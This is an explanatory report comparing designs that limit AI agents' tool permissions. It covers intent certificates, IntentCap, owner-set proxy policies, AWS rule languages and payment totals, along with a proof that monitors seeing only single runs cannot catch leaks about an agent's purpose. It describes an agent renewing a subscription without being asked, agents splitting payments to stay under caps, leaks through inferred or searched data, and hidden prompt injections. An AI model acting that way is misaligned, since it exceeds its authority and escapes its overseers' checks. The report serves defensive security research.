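| Design | Who decides the purpose | What the design relies on | How long a permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Governed Tool Authorization | The user, as rules or a model interpret the request | The gateway, correct standing rights, and accurate descriptions of what each tool does | Until a set time |
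| IntentCap | The user, by selecting files, naming destinations and giving approvals | The programs that extract these choices, label the source of each text, and check and enforce permissions | Until the agent uses it or it expires |
| OBPE | The data's owner; whoever configures the agent can only narrow the limits | The owner's judgement, the platform that identifies the agent, the proxy, its translation of each call, and the service itself | Until someone changes the policy |

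None of them relies on the agent's own model to obey the limits.

### A certificate that can only narrow

Zhu and Wang put a gateway between the agent and its tools. For the request "refund order 1042", a certificate would list the kinds of action the request calls for, the kinds it rules out, the order number, the largest permitted refund, an expiry time and a confidence score for the software's interpretation of the request.

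The gateway first hides tools that the request doesn't call for, such as a bulk export. When the agent calls one of the remaining tools, the gateway checks the details of the call. The call has to fall within both sets of limits:

permitted calls = calls within standing rights ∩ calls within the certificate

A wrong certificate can never give the agent more than its standing rights, but it can fail to narrow them to the current task. If the software interprets "refund order 1042" as "handle refunds", the certificate also lets the agent refund order 1043.

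Misreadings of this kind were common when Zhu and Wang gave three open-weight models 55 requests each. The models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. For example, a model might recognise that a staff member wants a refund but miss the order number. The gateway therefore asks for clarification when confidence is low. It holds risky or moderately uncertain actions as drafts, or asks a person to confirm them.

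Zhu and Wang then tested the whole system with the same models on 34 invented tasks, three times per model. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action took effect. However, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. In 24 of them the agent had inflated an amount, and in 16 a misleading tool description had led it to create a record. A busy reviewer might approve some of these drafts.

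The system finished none of the 108 harmless trials without review, and only 36 produced a draft for someone to approve. In 67 others, the model wrote a tool call that the gateway couldn't process, so malformed calls rather than caution caused most of the lost work. Stricter rules for reading certificates would have blocked all 40 unsafe drafts, but also 21 of the 36 useful ones. Zhu and Wang wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

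Depending on the model, 95% of runs finished within 10 to 50 seconds. The checks account for almost none of this time. In a local test without a model, the median time was about 0.25 milliseconds with certificates and 0.17 without them.

It is unclear how much of the safety came from the certificates, because Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without them. The underlying gateway already turned many risky changes into drafts, and in a scripted test of 176 tasks it let no unsafe action take effect even without certificates. In that test, the certificates removed unnecessary high-risk tools and stopped out-of-scope drafts. Zhu and Wang had written the correct certificates themselves, so misread requests could not affect that result.

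### Permissions that a model drafts and a program checks

IntentCap deals with the misread order number by controlling where each detail of a permission may come from. It distinguishes four sources:

- the user, who supplies the goal, the chosen records, the destinations and any approvals
- workflow instructions, which supply the steps
- tool descriptions, which define the inputs a tool accepts
- documents and tool results, which supply facts.

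For the refund, a language model drafts a permission and points to the words in the staff member's request that contain the order number. A fixed program checks that the request contains those words. The complaint may supply the reason for the refund, but not which order to refund. If the hidden instruction completely fools the model into drafting a permission for order 1043, the program finds no matching words in the staff member's request and refuses the permission, so the outcome does not change.

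This rule also restricts ordinary requests. If the member of staff writes "refund the customer's latest order", the order number comes from the database, not from them, so they would have to authorise that lookup as a way of choosing the order. IntentCap also gives no authority to a document of ambiguous origin pasted into the request. But if the member of staff types 1043 by mistake, the program will still approve the wrong refund.

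Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four collections of agent tests, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe actions. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, IntentCap accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that tracking the source of each detail matters.

The results are weaker evidence of how IntentCap would perform in use. Replayed attacks can't adapt to a refusal, and a list of legitimate actions doesn't show whether an agent would finish its task. Zheng and colleagues did not measure delay, which could be noticeable if a model has to draft a permission before each important action.

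### Tools reachable by another path

An agent can bypass even a perfect check on the refund tool if it can open a command line and contact the payment service directly. All three designs therefore need complete mediation, which means checking every access the agent attempts. IntentCap comes closest because it also translates permissions into operating-system limits on files, programs and network connections. OBPE keeps the service's credential behind the proxy, so the agent can't simply take it and use it outside the proxy.

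An approved tool can also start doing things it didn't do when it was approved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. Zhou and Zhang describe a case that is harder to notice, in which a tool keeps its name and inputs but starts forwarding data to an outside service.

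### Limits set by the data's owner

OBPE enforces written policies rather than trying to interpret each request. The owner of the order database writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and the refund agent's builder can add restrictions but can't remove the owner's. A proxy applies both policies to each call and its response. It can reject a call, hold it for approval, narrow a query, or remove records and fields before the agent sees them. For example, when the agent opens order 1042, the proxy could leave out the customer's phone number so that the agent can't leak it.

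The drawback is that the policy describes the agent's job, not its current task. A policy that allows refunds of up to €200 would also allow one on order 1043. The shop could add a rule requiring an open case in the ticketing software, but that would still allow the refund if order 1043 had an open case of its own.

Of the three groups, Millstone and colleagues ran by far the largest test with live models. They wrote 71 tasks for simulated versions of the business programs Jira and ServiceNow, and ran 3,621 trials with four Claude and GPT models. They mainly compared agents that had data-handling rules in their prompts against the same agents with OBPE added. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the agent, its answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took effect.

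| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |
| Security failure under a persistent simulated attacker | 74.9% | 0.9% |

Much of the fall in fulfilled tasks was intentional, because ten of the 71 tasks required something the policy forbade and two needed an approval that never came. With OBPE, agents fulfilled 72% of the tasks in which the proxy restricted a permitted request or its response, and 90% of those it passed unchanged. Only five tasks passed unchanged, too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

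The prompt rules mostly changed what agents said and had little effect on what data they received. The rules cut exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the agent in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

OBPE needs no extra model calls, but Millstone and colleagues didn't measure how much delay it adds. Setting it up could be a bigger problem than the delay. The proxy can remove a field only if it has a list of the fields in a response, and Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers provided one.

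### Data misused after a permitted read

Removing a field doesn't always keep its contents secret. In four of 1,065 trials with OBPE, the agent included a protected email address in its answer even though it had never received that address. It had inferred the address from a person's name and the company's usual email format.

In another trial, the agent couldn't see a column of email addresses but could search it. It searched for parts of addresses and reported that two records matched a partner company, then that one record matched each of two names. Banning searches on hidden fields would prevent this, but it would also break legitimate filters that depend on those fields.

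In a simpler case, the refund agent could read the address of the customer behind order 1042, as its task requires, and then email it to somebody else. Zhu and Wang say that their certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the data serves the declared purpose. OpenAI similarly says that requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't undo the read or stop the data from leaving by other routes. Permission to read data therefore needs a matching limit on where the data may go, and even then a series of permitted actions can be harmful in combination.

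### Permissions that widen during a long task

An agent can exceed what it was authorized to do even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

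OpenAI advises companies to pause the agent when it needs more permission and decide whether to grant a new one, instead of silently widening the old one. Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only searching and reading. After the user chooses a record, the agent gets a second certificate for deletion. In their prototype, certificates expire only at a set time, so one could outlast its step. They list expiry after a set number of turns or a completed action as future work.

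Delegation can also widen a permission. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the company ends up with two items. IntentCap's rule that a sub-agent's permission must be narrower than its parent's doesn't obviously prevent this. The agents need a shared count of purchases, and each must reserve its purchase before making it.

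Strict limits also cause more interruptions, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold. For example, approving "refund order 1042" could cover the lookup, the payment and the email, but a discount voucher would need a new decision.

### What companies can use now

OpenAI's guidance, published in August 2026, follows much the same sequence as the refund example. Each task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person who requested the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each of which covers one service and action and expires when the task ends. OpenAI also advises placing each limit close to the action it restricts, so the payment service itself should enforce the maximum refund. The guide includes little on deriving the right permissions from a sentence,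 which was the hardest part in Zhu and Wang's tests, and it reports no tests.

Companies can already buy software that checks an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such product in March. The product checks every tool call that passes through the customer's AWS gateway against fixed rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Customers can write the rules in the Cedar language or describe them in plain English for the software to translate.

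AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may issue refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The accompanying rule requires an amount below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The slip is harmless, but it shows that a rule can differ from its description even in the vendor's own manual. The rule also has no condition on the order number, so if John's agent requested a $40 refund on order 1043, the rule would allow it.

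A newer rule language, Dogwood, can take earlier calls into account. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes an agent that looks up a customer and then sends money to an account number it has made up. AWS's method of preventing this, which a Dogwood rule can enforce, is to allow transfers only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could similarly allow refunds only on the order that its ticketing software returned for the current case. It shouldn't allow refunds on every order the agent has looked up, because the agent could look up order 1043 and then refund it.

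These rules apply within a session, and the customer's application tells AWS which session a call belongs to. The shop should start one session per case and keep the agent from choosing the session identifier, because a new session would have no history to count against a limit. InfoQ (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together. A rule that adds up only completed transfers can let all three through because none has completed yet, so the rule should count requests instead.

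AWS's product is probably enough for the refund agent, because refunds follow a pattern and the ticketing software already knows which order each case concerns. The shop can first run its Dogwood rules in log-only mode to see which legitimate refunds they would have blocked. A general office assistant would benefit more from permissions that software derives from each request, but the software would also be more likely to misread those requests, because no ticketing system identifies in advance what each one concerns.

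## Why checking each action cannot fully enforce a purpose

An agent can break a limit through a series of actions that each obey it, so a good check has to account for earlier actions. For some purposes, even a complete record of a run isn't enough to tell whether the agent kept to its purpose, because the answer may depend on what the agent would have done with different private data.

### Payments that add up

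Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives an example of an agent getting around a spending limit. A company caps each payment at $1,000. When its agent receives a request to pay $5,000, it makes five payments of $1,000, and each one passes the check.

A running total stops this. After the first payment, the total for the request is $1,000. The second would raise it to $2,000, so the checking program refuses the payment. *AESP* (2026), a design for agent payments, includes checks on the size of each payment and on whether adding it to the total would exceed a limit.

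The company has to decide which payments to add together. A separate total for each agent won't catch five agents paying $1,000 each towards the same bill. Forrester describes a better method, which ties payments to the invoice number and allows only one payment per invoice, however many processes the agent starts. The number should come from the accounting system, because an agent that can make up invoice numbers can split one bill into five invoices.

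Refund limits have the same weakness. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, Madhuri Chandoor, whose company PromptHalo sells security for AI agents, describes a user who asks for ten $50 refunds because a single $500 refund would need human review. The shop's agent could avoid the approval step at €200 by splitting the €300 refund for the coffee machine into two of €150. If the system checked the total refunded on each order, the second refund would go to a member of staff.

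A budget limits how much an agent does, but doesn't ensure that it does the right things. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a hidden instruction makes an agent send a message that uses up its budget, and the monitor then blocks the agent's legitimate reply. Budgets can also prevent ordinary work. In a test of *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, the budget ran out after ten requests, and only half of the requests in normal use succeeded.

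### Disclosures that add up

The same method works for information. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Local Allow, Global Deny* on an AI agent that shared calendar details. The user's consent limited the total amount of disclosure, and each individual disclosure was within the rules. The agent ran on the model Qwen3-30B, with 60 runs for each guard.

| Guard | Runs that broke the consent rule |
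|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. The running total prevented every violation and blocked none of Pandey and colleagues' 120 harmless control runs. But the guard enforced exactly the rule the test measured, so the result mainly shows that the guard worked as designed. A second model, Gemma 4, never broke the rule even without a guard.

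### Two calendars with the same free slots

Pandey and colleagues' main example has nothing to add up. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when they are free or busy. The assistant may not reveal why they are busy. Suppose the user's calendar could be either of these:

| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 9 | Busy: ordinary meeting | Busy: confidential interview |
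| Slot 10 | Free | Free |
| Slot 11 | Free | Free |
| The assistant's offer | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

Both offers are truthful, and neither mentions a reason. But a colleague who has learned the assistant's habits can tell from the offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. If there were eight free slots, the assistant's choice could reveal which of eight reasons applied.

The leak can be accidental or deliberate. The assistant might leave a gap after interviews because they often overrun, or because it is following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email.

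Limiting the assistant's permissions to the task doesn't help, because the task requires it to read the calendar and offer a free slot. Labelling the private reasons with a purpose doesn't help either. If the software looks for labelled data in the offer, it finds none. If it restricts everything the assistant writes after reading the reasons, it blocks harmless offers too.

### The purpose condition

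Pandey and colleagues' condition compares two runs of the assistant. If the request is the same in both, and so is everything the purpose allows the assistant to take into account, the assistant must disclose the same thing. In symbols, for any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

- low(t) is the declared purpose and any other input that isn't sensitive, such as the request for a meeting.
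- hi(t) is the sensitive information the assistant can read, in this case the full calendar.
- D keeps only the part of that information that the purpose allows the assistant to use, which is whether each slot is free or busy.
- obs(t) is what the assistant discloses.
- α keeps only the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slot, the recipient and any stated reason.

The request and D's list of free and busy slots are the same for both calendars. But α produces slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the other, so the assistant violates the condition.

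Choosing D and α can take a lot of judgement in practice. For example, if α ignores the wording of a message, an assistant could reveal an interview by writing "Happy to meet" instead of "I can meet", and the condition would not count this as a violation.

### Why a monitor that sees one run misses the leak

Suppose a monitor sees a whole run and then decides whether to raise an alarm. The alarm is false if the run satisfies the condition on its own. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor with no false alarms detects no violations of the condition at all:

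1. Take any run by itself. The condition has nothing to compare it with except the same run.
2. A run has the same inputs and the same disclosure as itself, so it satisfies the condition.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag that run.
4. This is true of every possible run, so the monitor can't flag any run.
5. A violation consists of two runs. The monitor sees them separately, flags neither and misses the violation.

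In the calendar example, an assistant that always offers slot 11 reveals nothing about the user's day. But when the user has an interview, this assistant and the leaking one can produce identical runs, so a monitor that flags the leaking assistant on such a run must also flag this one. A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because one run doesn't show what the assistant would have offered with the other calendar.

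However, allowing no false alarms is a very strict standard. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it is choosing slot 11 because of the interview, a monitor that flags the run will probably be right. It could still be wrong, because the stated reason may not have affected the choice.

Most of the mathematics predates AI agents. Computer scientists call a rule about sets of runs a hyperproperty, and they already knew that monitors of single runs can't enforce every such rule. Pandey and colleagues apply this result to the purpose of an agent's work and identify when the problem arises.

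### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem still allows three ways to detect the leak:

- **Accept false alarms.** A monitor could block every offer that the assistant makes after reading the private reasons. This would stop the leak, along with most of the scheduling. A milder monitor could ask the user to confirm any offer that skips an earlier free slot.
- **Test the assistant separately.** An auditor could run it on pairs of calendars that differ only in the private reasons and compare the offers.
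- **Compare runs during use.** Before sending an offer, software could run the assistant again with a different reason in the calendar and check that the offer stays the same. This roughly doubles the computing cost.

A company can also prevent the leak instead of detecting it. If the calendar software gives the assistant only a list of free and busy slots, the offer can't depend on the reasons for those slots, but the assistant also can't know to leave a useful gap after an interview. If the assistant needs the reasons for other work, a separate run without access to them can write the offer.

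Another solution is to remove the assistant's choice. If it must always offer the earliest free slot, checking each offer on its own is enough, because the list of free slots determines the right answer. The theorem matters only when the purpose leaves the agent some freedom. For scheduling, hiding the reasons seems best, because it preserves most of that freedom and doesn't depend on detecting anything.

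The shop has a similar problem if its refund agent can read private notes about suspected fraud. The agent might promise most customers their money within three days but tell suspected fraudsters it will take five. The rules allow both promises, but the longer one reveals the suspicion. The shop could block the agent from reading the notes and let separate software decide which refunds need a fraud check.

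Randomness makes detection harder. A language model may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next with the same calendar. This variation reveals nothing about the private reason, so Pandey and colleagues use a statistical version of the condition for such models, which requires the offer to be independent of the private reason given the request and the free slots. Two runs are then too few to detect a violation. If the assistant offers slot 11 50% of the time with calendar A and 60% of the time with calendar B, an auditor needs nearly 400 runs with each calendar for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

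### Tests on models and guardrails

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models approve or block a scheduling assistant's actions in ten versions of the calendar example, each repeated three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking pairs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 leaking cases but also in 1 of 30 harmless ones, so its blocks probably just reflect general caution. All nine models always blocked an obvious violation in which the agent forwarded data to an outsider.

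The same models did much better when they saw both runs together. Eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. Seeing both runs makes detection possible, but the model still has to notice the difference between them. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, and a model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

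The result was similar in a working program built with LangGraph. A guard checked each action's permissions, purpose label, data sources and consent, and allowed all three of the assistant's actions with each calendar. A program that compared the runs flagged the leak.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails for agents and assessed which of eight types of failure each could catch. The eight types include the calendar leak, actions outside the user's task, disclosures beyond the user's consent and misuse of delegated authority.

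| Guardrail | What it examines | Types of failure it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, shown to a person | 0 of 8 |
| Task Shield | Whether each action fits the user's task | 1 of 8 |
| RTBAS | Where data came from and what depends on it | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL | The flow of data and control, and the agent's permissions | 5 of 8 |
| Fides | Labels for confidential and untrusted data | 7 of 8 |
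| SAFEFLOW | Similar labels, and the origin of the data | 7 of 8 |

All six miss the calendar leak because none compares two runs. The scores are based on the published designs, not tests of the software, so a guardrail with bugs could do worse. The zero for human approval seems too low, since a person who reads each action might well notice an email to the wrong recipient.

These tests don't show how often agents leak information this way. To find out whether a real model would, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of the eight types of failure:

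- In 10 runs, a tool result contained a hidden instruction to forward information to the wrong recipient. Claude refused every time.
- In 10 runs, the user allowed Claude to share only a narrow part of the calendar. Claude stayed within that limit every time.
- In 80 runs of the scheduling test, the slots that Claude offered did not depend on the private reasons.

With so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% in either ten-run test and 3.7% in the scheduling test, at 95% confidence. An early analysis of the scheduling test seemed to find a leak only because the software had counted a difference in wording. Pandey and colleagues read Claude's answers and found that it had offered the same slots in both conditions.

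The audit results are encouraging for this model, but the protection came from Claude's behaviour. A company that switches to another model would have to repeat the audit, because monitoring single runs couldn't reliably detect whether the new model leaks.

### Purpose as part of a best plan

An older paper, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012), defines purpose by looking at plans instead of comparing disclosures. It proposes that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a best plan for achieving that purpose. The plan must contain no redundant steps, but it doesn't have to succeed. A doctor who orders a test to diagnose a patient is acting for the purpose of treatment even if the test finds nothing.

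Most people seem to judge an action's purpose by the plan behind it rather than by whether the plan succeeds. Tschantz and colleagues asked 187 people about a hospital that was allowed to share medical records only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule even though the treatment failed. When the plan was only to save money, 71% said the worker had broken the rule even though the treatment succeeded.

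The definition leads to a method of auditing:

1. The auditor builds a model of the situation, with the available actions, their likely results and a score for how well each serves the purpose.
2. Software calculates the best plans for the purpose and excludes plans with redundant steps.
3. The software compares the recorded actions with those plans.
4. If the actions fit none of the plans, the audit finds a violation. If they fit at least one, it is inconclusive.

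In Tschantz and colleagues' main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician is allowed to send patients' records there only for treatment, but profits from each referral. In 90% of cases, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. In the rest, the physician needs the practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time.

A diagnosis scores 12 points, and each step of delay reduces its value, for instance by 10%. If the X-ray is clear, sending the record before making the diagnosis reduces its value from 12 points to 10.8. No best plan for treatment includes sending the record in this case, so the audit finds a violation. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 points, compared with 0 for giving up, so it is part of the best plan.

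This method could find misuse that ordinary permissions allow. If the refund agent reads order 1043 while refunding order 1042, the extra lookup delays the refund and contributes nothing to it. The audit would flag the lookup even if the agent's role allows it to read every order.

### Why an audit can be inconclusive

A physician who sends an unclear X-ray may be trying to treat the patient or to earn the fee. The record is the same in both cases, so an auditor who can't observe the motive can't tell them apart. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a purpose restriction. They think this matters little, because the physician is still doing the right thing, even if perhaps for the wrong reason.

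The audit can also flag honest people. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier version of the work, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) acknowledge that people don't always find the best plan. The same is true of AI agents. If the refund agent looks up order 1042 twice by mistake, the audit reports the redundant second lookup as a violation.

Plans that serve several purposes are harder still. In an example from the same report, a traveller from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. Driving to either city would be cheaper than flying, but only flying leaves time for both. The lecture's organisers could refuse to pay for the flight to Washington because the traveller would have driven there without the meeting. The employer could also refuse, because the flight to Washington doesn't serve the meeting in New York.

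The models also take effort to build, and the calculations can be slow. A single audit of a physician who remembers only the last three actions took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time. A refund has far fewer possible steps, so the shop could probably audit its agent much faster.

### Choices that are equally good

Tschantz and colleagues later extended the method to information that an agent may see but not use. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, give the example of an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It can show one of three advertisements:

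| Advertisement | Value when shown to a woman | Value when shown to a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The auditor calculates the best plan for a network that can't tell women from men. If visitors are equally likely to be either, that plan is to show advertisement 2 to everyone. A network that shows advertisement 1 to a woman fails the audit after a single run.

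This is compatible with Pandey and colleagues' theorem because the audit allows a kind of false alarm that the theorem rules out. For example, a network that shows everyone advertisement 1 doesn't use gender, but it fails the audit because its plan is poor.

Suppose advertisement 2 comes in two equally good versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice belongs to a best plan, so every run passes the audit, but which version a visitor sees reveals their gender. The same problem arises with the scheduling assistant if slots 10 and 11 are equally convenient.

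Tschantz and colleagues suggest comparing how the network treats women and men, and Pandey and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to detect the calendar leak. Another remedy is to make the network commit to one version before it looks up the visitor. The scheduling assistant could rank the free slots before it sees why the others are busy, and offer them in that order.
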